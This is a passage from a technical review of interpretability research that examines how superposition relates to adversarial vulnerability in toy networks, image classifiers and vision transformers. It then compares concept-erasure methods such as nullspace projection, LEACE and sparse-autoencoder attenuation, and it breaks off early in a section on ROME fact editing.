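where every direction has length 1. Before the ReLU, a change of length e in the input can move output i by at most e√(1 + Iᵢ), compared with e when there is no overlap. In the pentagon, Iᵢ is 1.5, so the output can move by 1.58e. The squared error is then 2.5 times what it would be without overlap, and 2.5 is also the number of features per dimension. By this calculation, vulnerability should grow in proportion to the number of features per dimension when the features share the space evenly.

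In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose as superposition formed, reaching more than three times that of a network without it. The rise closely followed the number of features per dimension. They limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length and calculated the best attack on each output directly from the weights. They had first tried gradient descent, but it worked badly on very sparse inputs because most ReLUs were at zero and gave no gradient.

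They also tried the reverse experiment. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input, far too large to count as slight changes. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain them without it. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where features with unrelated meanings can interfere because they share neurons.

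### Changing superposition and robustness in toy networks

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the experiment with 100 equally important features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was active from every input to 10% of inputs. Rarer features produced more superposition. With the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

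Those attacks target one output at a time, so they may miss a change that does more damage by spreading errors over many outputs. Gorton and Lewis therefore used a gradient attack on the total error for their main results, after adding a little noise so that the gradient wasn't zero. Vulnerability still rose with superposition, but it dipped sharply when the network stored its features as antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions along one dimension.

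The paper leaves the dip unexplained. The calculation with Iᵢ doesn't predict the dip, because it gives the same result for any even arrangement with two features per dimension. The ReLU is a more likely cause. When one feature of a pair is active with value 1, the other's reading is −1, and the ReLU keeps that second feature's output at zero until an attack raises the reading above zero. Whatever the cause, the dip shows that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

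Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs, so superposition may not be the only cause of the trend. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should weaken the trend, because inputs with fewer active features leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. They also trained networks on equal parts of clean and attacked inputs, which changes superposition without changing the underlying data. At any given sparsity, these networks had fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than ordinary networks. Features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network they examined as in its robust counterpart.

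The robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their level of superposition, so adversarial training must have done more than reduce the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that it also favours arrangements of features that are harder to exploit.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used the same kind of network to find out which features adversarial training drops. The data had 30 strong features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. A feature counted as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels, so the network could store all 100.

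The result is so clear partly because of the feature strengths chosen. Each attack was a tenth as long as the average input, or between 0.9 and 1.4 for these data. Weak features are never larger than 0.2, so one attack could erase every weak feature active in a typical input. An active strong feature is at least 4.7, so the same attack could change it by less than a third. Storing weak features brings little benefit when an attacker can erase or fake them. Elimadi notes that the results can be sensitive to the ratio between the strengths. Features with values close to the size of the attack would be a harder test.

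Adversarial training reduced the number of features in the network's 20 dimensions from 100 to 30, or from 5 per dimension to 1.5. The network still had more features than dimensions, so superposition had decreased but not disappeared.

Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more harmful interference than the others, but this result is less reliable. The paper calculates interference from WWᵀ. Since W has 20 rows and 100 columns, WWᵀ is a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden dimensions, not features. Comparing the 100 features requires WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. The paper describes comparing columns of W, so the code may have used the right matrix. But the paper also scales every column to length 1 before comparing them, which makes the tiny columns left by dropped features as long as the rest, even though the network barely uses those directions.

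The kept features had an interference of about −1, which Elimadi takes as a sign of antipodal pairs. However, the paper sums the overlaps without squaring them, and this sum is −1 both for an antipodal pair and for the pentagon, where it is 2 × 0.31 − 2 × 0.81. The squared version, Iᵢ, is 1 for the pair and 1.5 for the pentagon, so the two can be distinguished. These problems don't affect the count of 70 dropped features, which depends only on the column lengths.

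### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If overlap causes vulnerability, it should also determine which changes to the input work best as attacks. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a task in which the right answer is known even after an attack. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network must compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes before it scores each class.

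An attack can exploit the overlaps between the pentagon's five directions. Suppose a network uses one direction for each of five classes, and an input contains 1 unit of evidence for class 1, 0.8 for class 2 and none for the others. Because of the overlaps, class 1 scores 1.25 and class 2 scores 1.11. Adding 0.15 units of evidence for class 3 lowers the score of class 1 to 1.13 and raises that of class 2 to 1.16. The network now chooses class 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence and the evidence for class 2 hasn't changed.

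For a linear network, the best attack has a simple formula. Let E be the matrix that turns the input into activations, and let wₛ and wₜ be the directions of the original class and the target class. A change δ in the input raises the target's score relative to the original's by (wₜ − wₛ)ᵀEδ. For a fixed length, this is greatest when

δ ∝ Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

In the pentagon, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the five classes in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. It changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5 more than for the two classes it is meant to swap.

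Stevinson and colleagues then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for attacks. PGD repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's error while keeping the total change within a limit. The attacks it found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the gradient of the score difference has the same direction as the formula, so PGD should find something close to it whether or not the features overlap.

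In the control experiments, a network with as many dimensions as classes learned class directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any size tested. With the number of dimensions fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes grew. When the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

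As Shi and colleagues point out, the first of these controls removes the overlap by giving the network enough dimensions for every class, so it doesn't show that a network of fixed size can keep all its features and become robust by rearranging them. The task also favors the hypothesis, because a network without overlap can calculate the right answer exactly, so any change to the input that alters its answer also alters the right answer.

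The formula also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. The formula depends only on dot products, which stay the same if all the directions in a network rotate together. Two networks should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks if they arrange their features the same way. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of data. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, the arrangements varied widely and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlations between pairs of classes raised this to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

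For a more realistic test, they trained 12-layer vision transformers on several image collections, with a narrow layer before the final class scores. They measured how far each attack pushed the image towards every class except the original and the target. They then compared this with the overlaps between class directions in the narrow layer. For CIFAR10, which has ten classes, the correlation depended strongly on the layer's width:

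| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Correlation with the predicted pattern | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The other collections showed the same trend. On CIFAR100, for example, correlations fell from 0.61 to 0.34. A network can also develop a bottleneck without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, cut the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

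Some of this correlation would probably occur in any network. Each class score is the dot product of a class direction with the same final activations, so the scores of classes with similar directions tend to change together when the image changes. A high correlation shows that the overlaps shape an attack's side effects, but not that the attack would fail without them. Shi and colleagues report that the vision transformers' accuracy under attack was low at every width and changed little, even though the overlaps became much smaller in wider layers. If overlap in the last layer were the main cause of vulnerability, the wider networks should have been clearly harder to attack.

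Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary. It can't be necessary in general, because a detector can be easy to attack even when it has no other feature to overlap with. Suppose a single detector adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the same direction changes its output by 1, whereas random changes of the same size typically change it by 0.01. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, so superposition may be the main weakness in networks that are short of capacity and matter less elsewhere.

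### Adversarial training in image classifiers

Researchers can't yet change superposition in a large trained network without changing anything else, but they can change the network's robustness through adversarial training and see how this affects its features. The results of the two main studies that have done this with sparse autoencoders support different conclusions.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist adversarial attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because features should be harder for an autoencoder to separate when they are more numerous and crowded.

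Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another explanation, but redundancy would be one. If a network's neurons repeat each other more, its activations vary along fewer directions and are easier to reconstruct, whether or not the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale but not in the number of directions. Shi and colleagues also consider the link between reconstruction error and superposition untested.

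A second experiment counted the active latents for 100,000 images before and after two kinds of attack. The one-step attack follows the gradient once, while PGD follows it repeatedly.

| Part of ResNet18 | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
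| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The increase after PGD, to 2.8 times the clean number in the last stage, would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on natural images may also need more latents to describe any activation that natural images don't produce. Adding random noise that affects the last stage as much as PGD does would help distinguish these explanations.

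Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, and found that it doesn't. They counted effective features in networks ranging from one with a single hidden layer of 8 neurons to a ResNet18 of twice the normal width. The networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) or objects (CIFAR10), and the researchers made some tasks easier by using only two, three or five classes.

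With two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%, with the largest drops in early layers. With three classes, it often rose under weak adversarial training and fell under strong training. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't. They call these two situations abundance and scarcity.

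For the statistical analysis, they trained networks at attack strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They divided the number of effective features at each strength by the number at strength 0 and fitted a line to the results. A slope of 1 means 30% more features at strength 0.3 than at strength 0. They gave the tasks with two, three, five and ten classes difficulty scores from 1 to 4, and each step up in difficulty lowered the slope by 0.745, with a standard error of 0.122 (p < 0.001). At strength 0.3, the number of features as a percentage of the number at strength 0 was therefore about 67 percentage points lower with ten classes than with two.

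Width had the opposite effect. In networks with one hidden layer, the slope rose by 0.220 per unit of log width (standard error 0.037, p < 0.001). The narrowest networks lost features on every task, and the widest gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the slope also rose with width (p = 0.004), though this result rests on only four widths. At normal width, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers ended up with up to four times as many as before.

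Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Bereska and colleagues report that slopes were 1.467 lower for clothes than for digits, with an error of 0.156 and a t-statistic of −2.4. That difference and error would normally give a t-statistic of about −9, so it's hard to tell how certain this result is. The trends were also less reliable in fully connected networks (p ≈ 0.09) than in convolutional ones (p < 0.02), and some networks had fewer features with two classes than with three. The researchers have no explanation for these patterns.

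The slopes also combine measurements on clean and attacked images. If attacks activate more latents, as they did in Gorton and Lewis's experiment, stronger attacks could raise the count even if the network had learned no new features. Bereska and colleagues measured clean images separately and found that the difference was sometimes negligible and sometimes large.

A network can gain effective features without gaining superposition. Features have to overlap only when they outnumber the neurons, and the reported changes are relative to each network's original count. A layer of 512 neurons that goes from 50 effective features to 100 could still represent each one in its own direction. The results for wide networks contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces the number of features, but they don't establish whether overlap makes a network vulnerable.

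The extra features could be a form of redundancy. Bereska and colleagues warn that their measure counts every latent as separate information, so several latents for the same underlying factor inflate the count. An exact copy of a feature would share one latent with the original, but detectors that respond to the same concept in different images could each have their own latent. Bereska and colleagues propose training one autoencoder on a standard and a robust network together, which could show whether the robust network adds variants of existing features or replaces fragile features with new ones.

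### Fewer features, each spread more widely

Nanda and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet50 could lose far more neurons than a standard one before a new probe lost accuracy. This appears to support the idea that redundancy makes networks robust. It could also fit the results on superposition if robust training keeps fewer features and spreads each of them over more neurons. This explanation is inferred from separate experiments, since none of these studies measured all of these quantities in the same network.

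The toy networks fit the first half of this account, because adversarial training made them drop features that an attacker could easily erase. The results for narrow networks and difficult tasks also fit it. The better reconstruction of robust ResNet18 networks fits as well, since fewer features spread over the same neurons would make activations simpler.

Higher redundancy could follow from the loss of features alone. When a wide layer spreads its features out, a new probe needs only about as many neurons as there are features. A layer that drops half of its features can therefore lose more neurons before a new probe fails, even if it spreads each remaining feature no more widely than before. Redundancy would then be a by-product of robust training. The network would resist attacks because it had stopped relying on fragile features, and extra copies of the remaining features would do little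 against changes to the inputs they share.

The deep layers of ResNet18 on CIFAR10 don't fit this account, because their effective number of features increased up to fourfold. The comparison with ResNet50 also concerns a deep, wide layer, where we would expect more features based on the abundance pattern. The difference may come from the data, since ImageNet has a thousand classes and CIFAR10 has ten, so a network trained on ImageNet may have no spare capacity. It may also come from the measures, because the effective number of features rises when a network uses its existing features more evenly, even if it adds none.

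Two other results suggest that the number of features is only part of the explanation. Robust toy networks were less vulnerable than expected from their superposition, and the vision transformers remained easy to attack even when their class directions barely overlapped.

To test this account, researchers could train the same architecture on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, and measure its effective features on clean images. They could then remove random neurons without training a new probe, to see how much redundancy the network itself can use. A separate experiment would have to reduce the overlap in a network of fixed width without lowering its accuracy, then check whether attacks become harder. Shi and colleagues regard this as an open question, and one way to study it is to train networks for monosemantic features.

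## Erasing a concept from a network's activations

Concept erasure is meant to stop a network from using a concept by transforming its activations so that no classifier can detect the concept in them. The edit can fail by leaving some copies of the concept in place, or by damaging other concepts that share the same neurons. Avoiding one failure often causes the other, because removing more activity eliminates more copies but also does more damage to other concepts.

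### Removing neurons and removing directions

Suppose a concept z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and two neurons carry it, each with its own independent noise of variance 1:

x₁ = z + e₁

x₂ = z + e₂

Each neuron has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with z. Setting neuron 1 to zero does nothing to neuron 2, so the next layer can still read z with a correlation of 0.71. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) has a very different effect. It leaves neuron 1 with

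(x₁ − x₂)/2 = (e₁ − e₂)/2

and neuron 2 with the same value times −1. The two copies of z have cancelled, and no readout of any kind can recover it from what remains.

A hundred copies would be no harder to remove, because they all lie along the same direction, (1, 1, …, 1). One projection deletes them and leaves the other 99 dimensions unchanged. An engineer can therefore remove linear copies within one layer by projecting out the right direction, even though removing neurons one at a time fails.

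Setting both neurons to zero would also remove z, along with anything else they carry. If neuron 2 also carries an unrelated concept y, so that x₂ = z + y + e₂, zeroing both neurons destroys y, but the projection leaves it readable. If y is also 1 or −1, the projection lowers the correlation between y and its best linear readout only from 0.63 to 0.58.

### Iterative nullspace projection

In a real network, the engineer has to find the direction from examples. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) do this by training a linear classifier to predict the concept. Directions at right angles to the classifier's weights don't affect its output, and together they form its nullspace. After the activations are projected onto the nullspace, the classifier can no longer predict the concept. The researchers then train a new classifier on the projected activations, project again, and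 repeat until no new classifier does better than guessing the most common class. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

One round is rarely enough, because the direction that best predicts a concept is usually not the direction along which the concept shifts the activations. In the two-neuron example, suppose the noise in neuron 2 has variance 4 instead of 1. The best classifier then gives neuron 2 a quarter of the weight of neuron 1, so its direction is (1, 0.25). Projecting this out leaves activity along (−0.25, 1), which still has a correlation of 0.35 with z. A second round removes this remaining activity, leaving nothing of either neuron. Projecting out (1, 1) would have removed z in one step and kept the difference between the neurons.

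Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe, a set of vectors that represent English words. They labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the line from "she" to "he", so a linear classifier could initially separate the two groups perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by people, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%. They also used 300 classifiers to remove gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies, which lowered the accuracy of predicting each person's profession from 80.9% to 75.2%.

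The number of rounds is a poor count of a concept's copies. The two-neuron example needs two rounds, even though its concept shifts the activations along only one direction. The rounds are therefore weak evidence for Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeated the word-vector experiments with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means. That projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

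### LEACE

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a linear classifier cannot achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess if every class has the same mean activation, and that it always can if the means differ. The loss has to be convex, as it is for logistic regression. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, and with a convex loss, replacing the outputs for a class with their average never increases the loss. If all the classes share a mean, they also share this average output, so guessing it every time does at least as well as the classifier.

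Many edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit, including a constant shift, that does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. The matrix W rescales and mixes the neurons' activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and W⁺ reverses this. In the rescaled space, P keeps only the part of the activation that lies along directions correlated with the concept. LEACE converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it.

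In the example with unequal noise, the formula amounts to estimating z as 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂ and subtracting the estimate from both neurons:

x₁ − (0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂) = 0.2(e₁ − e₂)

x₂ − (0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂) = −0.8(e₁ − e₂)

The weights 0.8 and 0.2 are in the same proportion as the best classifier's. Nullspace projection subtracts activity along the classifier's direction. LEACE uses that direction only to estimate z, then subtracts the estimate along (1, 1), the direction in which z is added to the activations. The average squared change to the activations is 3.6 with LEACE, compared with 4.5 for an ordinary projection along (1, 1) and 7 for two rounds of nullspace projection.

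The difference is much larger in BERT. To erase part of speech, which had 18 categories, Belrose and colleagues needed to remove 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. The extra damage also changed where BERT appeared to rely on part of speech. With nullspace projection, BERT's predictions suffered most when the researchers edited layer 6. With LEACE, the edits did little harm before layer 8 and the most in layer 11.

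### What the guarantee leaves out

A nonlinear classifier can still detect a concept when the activations have the same mean with and without it. Suppose an activation is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the activation is −1 90% of the time and 9 otherwise. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression learns to make the same guess every time. But predicting the concept whenever the activation is below −0.5 is right 95% of the time if the two classes are equally common. A ReLU neuron in the next layer could apply this rule. Real representations also contain nonlinear patterns like this. After 35 rounds of nullspace projection on the word vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

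The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the means. On new examples, a small difference remains. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its squared size is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, at least for concepts with a strong signal.

LEACE's guarantee covers only the activations it edits, which is a larger limitation for anyone editing a whole network. The same concept may be present at other positions in the text, and attention heads can copy it back. Later layers can recompute it from information the edit left behind, and self-repair may strengthen other components that contribute to the same answer. LEACE also leaves the weights that produced the concept unchanged.

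Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit the edit for the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the second layer, fit the next edit there, and so on. They work in sequence because an edit in one layer changes the activations in every later layer, so they can't calculate all the edits from the intact model.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to scrub part of speech from seven language models and measured the prediction loss in bits per byte. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between neurons raised it to 3.24. They take the rise under LEACE as evidence that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and attribute the older method's additional rise to collateral damage. LEACE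 may also have caused some collateral damage, since in Pythia 12B it raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 a model could achieve using only the frequency of each token.

### Erasing nonlinear traces

Some early methods for nonlinear erasure map the activations into a larger space of nonlinear functions and erase the concept linearly there. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out that this hides the concept only from classifiers that are linear in the new space. In their main tests on BERT, nonlinear classifiers could still predict the concept with an accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier erasure method of any kind was applied.

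Obliviator, a method for erasing concepts, trains a series of small networks, each transforming the previous one's output. Training reduces a measure of statistical dependence between the output and the concept, while preserving the output's dependence on the original activations. With suitable settings, the measure is zero only if the output and the concept are independent. Obliviator brought nonlinear classifiers close to chance at predicting the concept on all three datasets tested, but it also made other information harder to predict.

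Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduce this problem with an autoencoder. An encoder compresses the activations into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the code and the concept's label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain the concept, and training penalises any dependence between the code and the concept. The code must still contain everything else the decoder needs to rebuild the activations.

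In the comparison, each method erased gender from biographies, and new classifiers were then trained on the results. The ranges for Obliviator cover its different versions, some of which use profession labels during erasure. The autoencoder doesn't use these labels.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
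| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

The BERT figure for gender is about what guessing would achieve. The LLaMA figure is seven points higher, so LLaMA's better profession accuracy partly reflects weaker erasure.

Simai and colleagues prove that their approach removes the concept completely and keeps all other information if three conditions hold: the decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, the code is fully independent of the concept, and the other information was already independent of the concept. Training doesn't guarantee the first two conditions. The biographies don't meet the third, because some professions have many more women than others.

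Both methods also produce a new representation that the original network's later layers were not trained to use. This is enough for sharing the erased data, but not for running the network without the concept. For that purpose, Simai and colleagues decode the code with a different label and use the resulting change to edit the network's own activations. This replaces one value of the concept with another, which is a weaker goal than erasure. In Qwen2.5-7B, shifting the label from toxic to non-toxic cut the average toxicity of generated text from 0.163 to 0.074. Perplexity, which is higher for less natural text, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. Tripling the strength of the shift cut toxicity to 0.018 but raised perplexity to 6.86 and made the text less relevant to the prompt.

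### How much can remain

Even an ideal method has to discard some information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what can remain. If r is the edited version of the activations x and reveals nothing about the concept z, then

I(r; x) ≤ H(x | z)

The left side is the information, in bits, that r keeps about x, and the right side is the uncertainty about x that remains once z is known. Suppose there are four equally likely activation patterns, two for each value of the concept. They carry 2 bits, and the bound is 1 bit. An edit can reach the bound by mapping the first pattern in each pair to one output and the second to another.

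The paper constructs edits that reach the bound whenever the concept's groups have the same set of probabilities for their patterns, as they do here. If the probabilities differ, the edits still remove the concept completely but keep less of the other information than the bound allows. In the paper's tests on artificial data, LEACE and nullspace projection left information about the concept in the activations, while two earlier nonlinear methods squeezed the activations into a small region and lost much of their other information. The theory assumes a finite set of patterns with known probabilities, which researchers have to estimate for real activations.

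A similar bound applies to any other property w that someone wants to keep. The edited activations can carry at most H(w | z) bits about w, so the more w depends on the erased concept, the less information about w can remain. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand to detect collapsed lungs while erasing the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without one. From these counts, the diagnosis has an entropy of 0.65 bits, and perfect erasure of the tube can leave at most 0.50 bits of information about it.

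Linear erasure can also help someone who knows the diagnosis look for the tube in this case. Suppose a linear score is higher by d for patients with a collapsed lung, whether or not they have a tube. Because the diagnosis is more common among patients with a tube, their average score would normally be higher by (0.88 − 0.11)d, or 0.77d. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal, so among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must score 0.77d lower than those without.

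He and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable when the task and the concept are associated. An edit that keeps any linear signal for the task can't hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis. This may also explain a result from the biographies, where LEACE reduced the gap between how often a classifier recognised men and women in the same profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but training a new classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158.

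Complete nonlinear erasure doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the concept z and another variable w are independent coin flips, and the edited activations record only whether the two match. On their own, the activations contain no information about z, but combined with w they determine it exactly. In a network, another layer or text position could supply w. A concept can therefore be recovered from two carriers together even if neither contains information about it separately, and a search that checks one carrier at a time would miss both.

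As an alternative, He and colleagues remove only the differences in means within each diagnosis. This still lets anyone guess the tube from the diagnosis, but a linear classifier regains most of the task accuracy it lost with LEACE. Leakage within each diagnosis was about the same as with LEACE.

### Removing sparse-autoencoder latents

An engineer can also use a sparse autoencoder to find the latents that respond to a concept, then reduce those latents and leave the others unchanged. This method has no guarantee like LEACE's, and a large dictionary may split the concept into several latents, some of which the engineer could miss. But a latent often responds to fewer concepts than a neuron does, so reducing it should do less damage to other concepts.

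Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B. They listed the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech and found that about 38% were shared by all four. With a dictionary of 16,000 latents, about 18% were shared. Many latents are therefore still polysemantic, and setting them to zero would affect other concepts.

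Their method, attenuation via posterior probabilities, reduces an activation only as far as its value points to the target concept. For an activation x and target concept c, it calculates

P(c | x) = p(x | c) / Σₘ p(x | cₘ)

x′ = (1 − P(c | x)) · x

Here p(x | c) describes how often the neuron or latent takes the value x on inputs with concept c, and the sum covers all the concepts in the dataset. If a value is equally common for four news topics, P is 0.25 and the method keeps three quarters of the activation. If the value occurs almost only with sports, the method removes nearly all of the activation. Values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target's mean stay unchanged, because there are too few examples to estimate their probabilities.

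The next table gives results for neurons and for a dictionary of 65,000 latents. The selective drop is the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes, in percentage points. The last column shows the increase in perplexity from setting the latents to zero instead.

| Dataset | Selective drop, neurons | Selective drop, latents | Perplexity increase, neurons | Perplexity increase, latents | Perplexity increase, latents set to zero |
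|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 | 30.2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.71 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 60.1 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.76 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 23.1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 5.46 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 11.3 | 39.9 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 3.89 |
| Named entities | 7.9 | 50.7 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 3.05 |

Editing latents was more selective on every dataset and usually did less damage to the model's general predictions. Setting whole neurons to zero did far more damage, raising perplexity by 11 to 24. In the Gemma experiments, attenuation raised perplexity least in all 25 comparisons, but a rival method that multiplies each neuron or latent by a fixed factor achieved a larger selective drop in 14 of them. Fereidouni and colleagues measured whether the model could still name the concept, but didn't train new probes on the edited activations. Their results therefore show that the method suppresses a concept's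 effect on the output, but the information itself may remain.

A model can sometimes depend on a few latents for most of a function. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B on tasks that it has to learn from the prompt. In the Word Content task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of words, and the model has to give the right label when one of these groups appears among unrelated words. In a type of autoencoder called TopK, the researchers found nine latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples. On examples that the intact model answered correctly, removing all nine at the last position of the prompt lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

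Self-repair evidently didn't make up for the loss of these nine latents. The results varied widely with the task and the type of autoencoder, however, even though the language model was the same. Each cell gives the number of latents removed and the accuracy that remained:

| Task | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder | Matryoshka autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5 latents, 95.7% | 5 latents, 65.1% | 4 latents, 64.3% |
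| Word Content | 25 latents, 76.5% | 9 latents, 18.4% | 14 latents, 19.9% |
| Applying a made-up rule | 78 latents, 71.3% | 22 latents, 47.1% | 20 latents, 17.9% |
| Translating a word | 27 latents, 89.9% | 14 latents, 72.9% | 16 latents, 66.0% |

A concept can resist removal because the latents to remove were poorly chosen, as well as because the network represents it redundantly. Most of the accuracy on Word Content survives the loss of 25 latents from the ReLU autoencoder. The TopK result suggests that those 25 missed much of what the model was using, so the surviving accuracy isn't enough to show that Word Content has many backups.

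The nine latents are not specific to Word Content. They must include four of the five TopK latents for copying a sequence, given the overlap that Hoang and colleagues report, so removing them would probably impair copying too. A body of facts can also involve many more than nine latents. For the facts linking cities to their countries, a different selection method picked out 2,828 latents in the same TopK autoencoder.

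## Editing facts in the weights, and why removed concepts return

Concept erasure edits only activations, so it has to run every time the network does. Model editing permanently changes a few weights to alter one fact or behaviour. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Model editing and unlearning can both appear to succeed while the old knowledge stays recoverable, and spare copies of that knowledge are only one possible reason.

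### Rank-one model editing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a language model recalls a fact. Their method, called causal tracing, starts by running the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which makes it lose the answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one internal activation to its value from the normal run. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carried information about the answer.

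Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject.

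Rank-one model editing (ROME) treats an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The layer's first weight matrix turns the subject into a pattern of neuron activity, the key k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME changes W so that the key for the Space Needle, k\*, produces a new value, v\*, which makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris.

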